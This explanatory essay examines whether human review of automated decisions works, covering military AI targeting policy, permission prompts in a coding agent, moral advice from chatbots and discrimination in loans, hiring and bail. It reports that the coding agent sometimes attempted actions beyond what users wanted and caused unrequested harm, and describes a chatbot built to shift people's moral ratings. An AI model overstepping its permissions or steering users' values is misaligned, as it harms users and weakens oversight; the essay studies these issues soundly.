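Military planners expect the human role to shrink. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the doctrine's new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would replace prior review with monitoring. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

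The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is not publicly clear whether a new text has replaced the 2023 one. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An operator could do both without approving anything in advance.

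Congress may set firmer requirements. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June. The bill would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law and require that operators can intervene or switch to manual control. It would also require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. Without those records, nobody can establish afterwards what a reviewer could have noticed. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and as of the summer it was unclear whether the Senate's language would stay in the bill.

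The Pentagon does not always follow its guidelines for responsible AI, which are not binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some at an early stage. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

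The Pentagon is preparing to use far more of these weapons. It plans for a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027, according to an internal November memo that Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). International rules are unlikely to come sooner. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The participants gave themselves two more years to draft proposals.

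### Software agents that ask permission

A software agent is a program that does a task on someone's computer in many small steps, such as editing files and running commands. Some agents ask the user for approval before each step that could do damage. This is prior review, but the commands are usually harmless and the user is often in the middle of other work. At the benefits office's pace of 58 seconds per decision, reviewing 200 requests would take more than three hours.

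Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. The company believes that many users approve requests by reflex.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this, because it is just 100% minus the override rate and has the same weakness. If 3% of requests were harmful and users rejected exactly those, their review was perfect, but if 6% were harmful, they caught at most half of them.

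Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts a task, so they don't approve everything. But plans aren't a fair comparison with individual commands, because users can reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted, whereas most commands are routine.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out requests that users never see. About half of the active users of the command-line version have created a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. If users exempt mostly safe commands, the remaining requests are riskier than average, which makes a 97% approval rate more worrying. But many of the rules are so broad that they allow almost any command, including dangerous ones. Users with these rules have responded to the queue of requests by approving commands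 in advance instead of reviewing them.

An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence because Anthropic knew the right answer. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a programming study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

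That is lower than any catch rate in the laboratory experiments described earlier, even though the command was supposed to be obvious. This suggests that, at least in this setting, most people approved requests without reading them. The decline during the session fits fatigue, but testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 13.6% figure. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a destructive command would have done them no harm. Anthropic does not report their wrong-override rate. The company also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which it made the default for many customers in August 2026.

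That automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on actions Claude had actually attempted, it caught 83% of the 52 that went beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker than the experiment.

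People can stop an agent when they look closely at what it has produced. In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, a human maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when those actions involve high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. A developer who sees only a few such requests a day, because software has handled the rest, could spend several minutes on each.

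## How do reviewers judge whether a decision is ethical?

More time helps a reviewer find a wrong date or a dangerous command, but it helps less when everything in the file is correct and the decision still seems cruel.

A reviewer may have to judge whether an automated decision is factually correct, whether it follows the rules, and whether it is morally acceptable. Suppose a 58-year-old man with a chronic lung disease receives €600 a month in benefits. In December he misses a compulsory appointment at the job centre and doesn't answer the reminder. The rules set a penalty of 30% for three months, so the system proposes to cut his benefit by €180 a month from January. The case handler finds that the attendance record is accurate and that the system has applied the rules correctly. But the file also contains a doctor's letter and a note that the man's heating runs on a prepaid electricity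 meter, so with €180 less he probably can't keep his flat warm.

The handler can settle the factual question with records and phone calls, and the legal one by reading the regulations, but he must still decide whether it is right to leave a sick man in the cold. The legal and ethical questions overlap, because many rules contain moral terms. If the regulations exempted cases of "undue hardship", the handler would have to decide whether a cold flat counts as undue hardship before he could say whether the cut was lawful. In this example, the regulations have no such exemption, but the handler may cancel a penalty, postpone it or spread it out.

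### Working through the heating case

The most obvious consideration is harm, and whether anyone can undo it. If the office cuts the man's benefit and later reverses the decision, it can repay the €540 but can't undo a winter in hospital with pneumonia. If it wrongly keeps paying him, it loses €540 at most. This favours waiting, but two careful handlers could still disagree about how likely the harm is, because the file doesn't show whether he has savings or a sister who will pay for the electricity.

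A handler can also ask whether the penalty is proportionate to its purpose, which is to get people to come to appointments. Losing €180 in January leaves this man without heating, while a healthy man who lost it in July would have fewer evenings out. Spreading the penalty over nine months at €60 would cost him the same amount and might keep the heating on. Some handlers would object that legislators already weighed this when they set the penalty at 30%, and others would reply that legislators had an average claimant in mind.

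The man's consent gives limited guidance. In one sense he agreed to the penalty when he signed the conditions, but he would have had no income if he had refused. Disagreements about his rights are harder to resolve. One handler may think that everyone has a right to a warm home in winter and that no penalty should leave anyone without one, while another may see warmth as one important interest among several.

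If the office cut 40 other claimants' benefits last month for the same offence, sparing this man looks unfair to them. A handler could answer that his case is different because he is ill and it is winter. But some of the 40 may also have been ill and never sent a doctor's letter, in which case the office would be favouring claimants who are better at paperwork. Handlers can also feel more sympathy for claimants from certain backgrounds, and leniency based on that is discriminatory.

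Finally, the people who wrote the rule may not have foreseen a case like this. Suppose the regulations excuse claimants who were in hospital or recently bereaved, but do not mention those who were ill at home. One handler will see an oversight that the legislators would have wanted him to correct, while another will see a deliberate choice, since illness at home is common and hard to verify.

After reviewing the same case, one handler might approve the cut, a second might postpone it until April and a third might cancel it. They may disagree partly because experience has taught them different lessons, even if they all read the file correctly and reasoned carefully. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes experiments in which people worked through 13 moral dilemmas and saw the result of each choice. Those results affected whether they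 relied on rules or on weighing costs and benefits. A handler who spared a claimant and later learned that the claimant had lied might well become stricter.

### Judging without an answer key

In the heart-sound experiment, the researchers knew which recordings were abnormal, so they could count how many errors people caught. Nobody has a comparable list of right answers to moral questions. Some answers are still better than others, and almost everyone would reject some decisions, such as cutting off a dying woman over a form she was too ill to sign. But in disputed cases, the only way to establish the right answer is to ask more people for their judgement. If an office wrote down its own answers and marked its handlers against them, it would be measuring whether the handlers agree with the office.

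Agreement between reviewers can partly substitute for a known correct answer. Suppose 70% of reviewers would approve cutting off a man's heating and 30% would not. Two reviewers picked at random would reach the same decision only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so whether the man kept his heating would depend heavily on who reviewed his case. High agreement is harder to interpret. Reviewers may agree because the case is clear, because they share a prejudice, or because they have all seen the same recommendation.

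An office can also examine a handler's reasons. It can check whether he mentioned the lung disease and dealt with the best argument against his decision, and whether his reason would apply equally to a claimant he disliked. Good reasons are some evidence of good judgement, but people can decide first and find the reasons afterwards.

Consistency across cases is the easiest of these to test. The office can show a handler the same case again some months later, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name. A handler who changes his answer without a good reason was wrong at least once. But consistent answers don't show that a handler judges well, because one who signs everything without reading it would also pass the test.

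### How often ethics committees disagree

Research ethics committees have a job similar to the moral part of the handler's. They decide whether a study on people may start, and although they usually have far more time than he does, they still often disagree. Kass, Hyder and colleagues (2007), in *The Structure and Function of Research Ethics Committees in Africa*, note that many American and international studies have found that different committees reach different conclusions. In a more recent interview study, *Researchers' views on, and experiences with, the requirement to obtain informed consent*, one researcher recalled applying to seven committees and getting different feedback from each.

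Ethics committees can reach very different decisions on the same project, as happened with a European study of the genetics of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study was observational, so it didn't test a treatment on anyone. According to *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study*, decisions differed between hospitals within three countries, and a fourth country didn't let any of its citizens take part. Italy and Israel had national guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently, so only some of the willing centres got approval.

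Some of this variation may come from differences in countries' laws rather than in morality, so disagreements between committees in the same country are better evidence of moral differences. Committees also discuss each proposal, which should moderate their members' more unusual opinions, so handlers who decide alone may differ even more.

Administrators have responded with checklists and standard procedures. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* reports that these have generally worked for common issues, and that some people conclude committees should only apply the code consistently. The paper disagrees because new research keeps raising more abstract problems. A benefits office could similarly make its handlers agree by telling them to consider only the facts and the rules, but then nobody would ask about other things that matter, such as whether a claimant has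 heating.

### How machine advice shifts moral judgement

Human moral judgement adds most to an automated process if people form it independently of the machine. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) tested whether they do in three online experiments with 1,593 US residents. Participants imagined, for instance, that they were recruiters choosing between a friend and a better-qualified stranger. An adviser told some that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable and others that it wasn't. The table shows how many then leaned towards the friend.

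| Adviser | Told it was unacceptable | Told it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm that imitated impartial people | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm that imitated convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice but not the advice of the algorithm that imitated criminals. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would provide an algorithm for this purpose unless it worked. Krügel and colleagues tested the human criminal after the algorithm instead of assigning people at random to one or the other, which weakens the comparison. The result for the algorithm whose basis was unknown was also only marginally significant. Still, about three quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice, which is hard to reconcile with the size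 of the shifts in judgement.

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the same researchers asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed these answers to people judging the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. In one version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a stranger off a bridge. After reading ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push him, compared with 25% of those who read an argument against it. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants said the advice had not affected their judgement.

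These figures cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The advice may have had the most influence on people who remembered it, so the true effect could be smaller.

The researchers then removed ChatGPT's arguments and kept only its recommendation. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports the experiment, run in May 2023 with 1,269 people. Without arguments, 77% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it and 23% when it advised against it. With arguments, the figures were 70% and 27%, not significantly different. The researchers suggest that people in a moral dilemma welcome any way out and justify their choice afterwards. If so, an explanation on the handler's screen may do little to help him judge whether the recommendation is fair. By the time the paper appeared, ChatGPT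 recognised the trolley problem and no longer recommended either choice, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence about people.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, report the opposite about reasons. In their experiment with 165 people in Russia, some participants heard a supposed AI answer moral dilemmas in ways that went against common opinion. The AI swayed people more when it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification than when it gave only an answer. With the justification, it swayed them about as much as a unanimous group of six people did. But the paper's description of its main measure is confusing. It treats answers close to a control group's as a sign of conformity, although the control group had received no advice, so a close match would suggest that people had resisted the AI.

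Trolley problems take minutes and have only two answers, so they are a poor imitation of official work. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer by studying 62 US military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human assistant for three months. The cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their assistant then advised them to minimise total deaths, which here meant sacrificing more civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. All the cadets received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked again.

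Advice can also have lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then had them discuss some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them, but the researchers say their checks ruled out this explanation.

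Other evidence suggests that people don't accept everything an AI tells them. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found across two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's, but had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people were more willing to act on an AI's moral verdict if it matched what they already believed. A handler who thinks claimants are lazy may easily accept the heating cut.

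People are also wary of AI advice when they can choose whose advice to take. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants initially preferred the AI's ethical advice in 27% of dilemmas. This rose to 47% once they had seen how good it was, and to 53.7% when they didn't know the source. But a handler doesn't choose his adviser, and he sees the recommendation as soon as he opens the file. It is presented as a 30% cut to the benefit, not as moral advice, so he may not notice that the decision raises a moral question.

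### The signature and the moral crumple zone

A human signature can make a decision more ethical only if the person signing would refuse to sign some bad decisions. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that people who could have corrected a machine's bad decisions took advantage of them instead. They recommended reversing the roles, so that a person decides and the machine corrects. In a seminar, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea".

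That claim is too broad. Call workers in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and they had nothing to gain from ignoring them. A case handler doesn't keep the €180 either, though his manager may want to save money. The experiment is a better guide to how reviewers behave when their employers profit from the machine's mistakes.

A signature might also help by making someone feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into trouble, a support system offered them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. The last flight always ended in a crash. People offered only one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, even though they could have rejected that action. People offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six.

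The study tested monitoring rather than prior review, but its result suggests that a handler whose screen offers little besides an "approve" button will feel that the decision isn't his. An office could make him feel responsible again by adding a second button, even a useless one, so a reviewer's sense of responsibility doesn't prove that he has any real control. Feeling responsible also didn't improve performance. The people with one option made the best decisions, because the system had already removed the wrong options.

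Other people may hold the reviewer responsible whether or not he feels responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the reputation of the system and of the people behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but designers had given them a misleading control room and managers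 had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters.

The case handler is in a similar position. If the man with lung disease dies in February, the office can produce a form signed by the handler. Legislators set the penalty at 30%, managers decided how many files the handler had to clear that day, and designers decided whether the doctor's letter appeared on his first screen or his ninth, but none of them signed the form. Following a machine's advice may also protect him from blame slightly less than following a colleague's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when someone had followed advice, observers shifted more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, though the difference was tiny.

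Requiring a human signature can even make decisions less ethical. Legislators may be more willing to pass a harsh rule if they expect case handlers to spare the hardest cases, while handlers may sign because they assume legislators have already considered those cases. If both happen, nobody judges whether it is right to apply the rule in those cases.

The handler does bear some blame if he read the doctor's letter, had the power to postpone the cut and signed anyway. Elish's idea applies to people with little control, so it shouldn't excuse those who had control and didn't use it.

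### The case for mercy

So far, inconsistency has counted against reviewers. An opposing view holds that mercy and discretion are valuable even when people exercise them unevenly. Mercy means treating someone better than the rules require, so nobody can demand it as a right. If one handler spares the man with lung disease and another would not have, he stays warm and no other claimant is worse off. Similarly, a teacher who extends a deadline for a struggling student does a good thing even if the teacher next door would have refused.

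A system that applied the rule perfectly would be more consistent than the handlers, but its decisions could still be cruel. Suppose 100 sick claimants face the same cut in winter and 30% of handlers would spare them. About 30 claimants would keep their heating, compared with none under the system. Anyone who objects to the inconsistency has to explain why it would be better for all 100 to lose their heating.

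The best reply is that the office could spare all 100. Its leniency could also be unfair, because claimants who write well or resemble the handler may get more than their share. The handler is using public money and power, so a claimant he refuses can reasonably ask why her neighbour got more. This is a good argument for making him write down his reasons, but a weaker one for removing his discretion, which would eliminate the 30 good decisions along with the unfairness.

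Legislators can also learn from how handlers use their discretion. If handlers keep cancelling winter penalties for people with lung disease, and the office records why, legislators can see that the rule needs an exemption. Once they add it, claimants with lung disease no longer have to rely on a handler's discretion.

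## Do reviewers stop discriminatory decisions?

In the heating case, the handler could see a reason for leniency because the doctor's letter was in the file. One person's file rarely shows discrimination, because discrimination means treating that person worse than another in the same position, and the reviewer may never open the other person's file.

Suppose a bank's loan software receives 1,000 applications from each of two equally qualified groups, and approves 600 from the first group and 480 from the second. With equal treatment, it would have refused about 400 applications from the second group, for reasons such as a short credit history, instead of 520. Nobody can say which 120 refusals are the extra ones. They are probably borderline cases, so a loan officer who reviews one will usually find a plausible reason for the refusal, and she can uphold them all in good faith without stopping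 any of the discrimination.

She is also unlikely to notice the pattern from experience. If she sees ten random decisions from each group, the second group will do at least as well as the first more than a third of the time. With 100 from each group, that happens only about 5% of the time, but she would have to keep count and see approvals as well as refusals. If she reviews only refusals, she sees 520 from one group and 400 from the other, and she can't compare the refusal rates unless she knows how many people in each group applied.

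Different treatment within a matched pair is harder for the bank to explain away than a gap in approval rates. A matched pair is two files with the same income, debts and credit history but from different groups, and the reviewer checks whether the software treated them alike. If the bank showed her only the approval rates, 60% and 48%, it could say that the second group had weaker applications, because two groups of applicants are rarely equally qualified.

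The bank can also run the same file through the software twice, changing only the applicant's group. If the software uses the group directly, about 12 in every 100 of the second group's applications should change from a refusal to an approval. But this test misses indirect discrimination. If the software marks people down for living in certain districts, and most of the second group lives there, changing the group on the form doesn't change the decision.

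A numerical standard may not help either. The second group's approval rate is exactly 80% of the first group's, so this software would just meet the 80% standard from the earlier job interview example.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

Reviewers may fail to stop discrimination even when someone tells them about it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

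The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. In a task representing work, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In a task representing loan repayment, they received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and then decided how much to send back to the lender.

The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. For the "fair" AI, the researchers first tried software that corrects for bias, but they could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so they left both out. This reduced the AI's accuracy from about 91% to 85%, although the researchers didn't check either figure on separate data.

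The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. Each professional earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the points the AI gave for each characteristic, so a professional could see, for example, that an applicant had gained points for being a man.

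The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

The professionals often ignored the AI, but it still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, the gender bias reversed, and they discriminated against women and Italians.

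Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias. If so, making reviewers more sceptical of machines will not necessarily stop discrimination. These reviewers often overrode the AI, but partly to suit their own preferences. Before the task, both Germans and Italians tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality. People who stated a preference acted on it to about the same extent whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers had worried that a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, but found no sign of this.

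The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, all volunteers. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put their employer first. They thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, but wanted more guidance on when to override the AI and more feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

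The experiment paid the professionals more if they chose applicants who performed well, and paid them nothing for being fair. The result is therefore good evidence about reviewers whose employer rewards performance and only warns them about discrimination, but weaker evidence about reviewers whose employer tells them to prevent it and checks whether they do.

### Equally qualified candidates

The applicants in the Commission's experiment differed in education, income and interview score, so the professionals had other grounds for choosing. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) removed most of those grounds. In their experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people in the United States read five résumés for a job and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two white men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men were equally qualified. The researchers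 included a fifth, unqualified man to check that people were paying attention and to disguise the study's purpose.

Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take more from one racial group than from the other. The researchers recorded which group each person favoured.

Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice from a simulated AI. The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, or on the reverse of those preferences. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

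| Advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, people also tended to follow the AI's recommendations. They favoured white candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 14% when it recommended only non-white ones.

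With moderately biased advice, human review removed essentially none of the bias. It would be unfair to blame individual participants, because each saw moderately biased advice for only one job, far too little to reveal a pattern. The four candidates were equally good, so any choice was defensible, and it was reasonable to follow the AI's advice. The discrimination appeared only when the researchers added up everyone's choices, as with the 120 loan refusals.

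People noticed the severe bias more easily. Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, says in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. But most people still accepted its advice when it recommended both white candidates and neither of the other two, which is fairly obvious bias.

Participants who said afterwards that the AI's advice was unimportant mostly resisted severely biased advice when it matched common stereotypes, for example by recommending only white candidates for high-status jobs. Their choices shifted by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 49 points when the advice was equally biased in the opposite direction. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people may look for the discrimination they have heard about and miss other kinds.

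These participants followed the advice much more closely than the professionals in Italy and Germany did, probably in part because the candidates were equal and participants had little else to go on. Most participants were not recruiters, but hiring experience did not noticeably affect the results.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether taking an implicit association test would help. The test is a sorting exercise that uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone associates, say, white people with high status. Many employers already use it in unconscious bias training. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

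Taking the test first affected choices for high-status jobs differently from choices for low-status jobs, and that difference was statistically significant. However, none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant, and the researchers did not show that the test made people follow biased advice less closely. HCAMag's report of a 13% drop in bias therefore overstates the result.

Taking the test may have pushed people's choices away from stereotypes, whatever the AI recommended. If the software already favoured Black candidates for a management job, this would make the imbalance worse. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so the researchers suggest that other reminders about stereotypes might also work.

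### How discretion can widen racial gaps

Call workers in Allegheny County had information that the scoring model lacked, so their departures from its scores helped families. Judges in American criminal courts often see a risk score for a defendant and may depart from it, but their departures can also help some groups more than others.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores for sentencing. The judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims other than reducing risk. The scores led to no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

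An earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. Many people would consider this good judgement, since youth is a common reason for mercy. But the same discretion also allows judges to favour white defendants, knowingly or not. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) cites Stevenson and Doleac as finding that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

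Albright studied bail in Kentucky. When a judge sets money bail, the defendant must pay it to leave jail before trial. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

At the time of Albright's study, Kentucky calculated a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again from twelve questions, such as whether he had missed a court date before. Judges learned whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases. Judges could still set money bail if they disagreed. In the months before the law, they had spared only 32% of these defendants money bail.

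The recommendation increased judges' leniency more for white defendants than for Black defendants. Before the law, similar shares of Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised that share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges' discretion widened the overall racial gap. Across all risk levels, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If the recommendation alone had decided every case, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

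Most of this difference came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. For example, suppose two judges in different counties each see 1,000 lower-risk defendants. The first judge sees 100 Black and 900 white defendants, and the second sees 400 Black and 600 white defendants. Before the recommendation is introduced, both judges set no money bail for 30% of each group, so there is no racial gap. The first judge then follows the recommendation more often and sets no money bail for 50% of each group, while the second judge changes nothing.

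| | Black defendants spared money bail | White defendants spared money bail |
|---|---|---|
| First county | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 |
| Second county | 120 of 400 | 180 of 600 |
| Both counties | 170 of 500 (34%) | 630 of 1,500 (42%) |

There is now a gap of 8 percentage points, although each judge treats Black and white defendants identically. An inspector who examined either judge's decisions would find nothing wrong, even with a complete breakdown by race.

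Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky. Fewer than 5% of defendants were Black in over half of its counties, but over 30% were in a handful. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the recommendation, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by about 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response was about 4 points weaker for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of Black defendants the judge saw.

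The reason these judges responded less is not as clear. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases someone without bail may get the blame if that person commits a crime. Albright suggests that the recommendation let judges shift some of this blame to the legislature, but that it may have protected them less in racially mixed places. However, the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so something else about city courts could explain the link.

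The estimated overall effect of the recommendation also depends on the analysis. In the 2025 revision of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright lowered the estimated increase in lenient decisions for borderline cases from 50% to 30–40%. The results on race come from the 2024 version.

The score may still have been unfair. Black defendants scored higher mainly because they had more missed court dates and prior convictions on record, and those records could partly reflect whom the police chose to arrest. But the score and the recommendation were the same for everyone who gave the same answers, so neither can explain why the gap grew among people with identical scores.

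### Would group data or a fairness duty help?

Reviewers might do better if they were shown how each group was faring. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Commission's experiment, proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test this.

Some indirect evidence supports this. In an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), cited by Wilson and colleagues, 260 people received recommendations from an AI that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. They relied less on the recommendations when they noticed the bias. The professionals in Italy and Germany, however, followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one despite an explicit warning. But a warning that a system *may* discriminate is easier to ignore than a report that it approved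 60% of one group and 48% of the other.

Even with those figures, the loan officer would struggle to correct the problem case by case. She could equalise the approval rates by overturning 120 of the second group's 520 refusals, but she doesn't know which applicants were refused because of their group. If she chose at random, only about 28 of the loans would go to those applicants, and about 92 would go to people the software would have refused in either group. She would do better to re-examine the strongest refused applications, and better still to get the software fixed. Group data are therefore most useful to someone who can change or suspend the system.

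In Kentucky, even that person would have needed figures for the whole state, because separate figures for each judge could have looked perfectly fair.

Reviewers might use such information differently if they had a duty to prevent discrimination. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so EU law arguably imposes such a duty already. But the duty is hard to enforce while people disagree about what is fair, as in the job-interview example.

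The Commission's experiment doesn't show that such a duty would fail, because the professionals were warned but had no duty to act, and their pay depended on performance. The interviews suggest that a duty would work best if employers adopted it as their own policy and gave clear instructions on when to override. People who put their company's interests before their own sense of fairness may well discriminate less if the company tells them to.

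Of the measures tested in these experiments, changing the AI has the clearest support. The fair AI removed the gender bias in the professionals' choices, even though they followed its recommendations only loosely. It did not remove their nationality bias, which they also showed without any AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations check reviewers' overrides for bias as well as the AI's recommendations.

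A bank could hide applicants' gender and nationality from its reviewers. This would make it harder for reviewers to favour their own group, but it would also keep them from seeing whether the software favoured a particular group. Someone else at the bank would then have to compare approval rates between groups.

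## Why does knowing the outcome distort the judgement of a reviewer?

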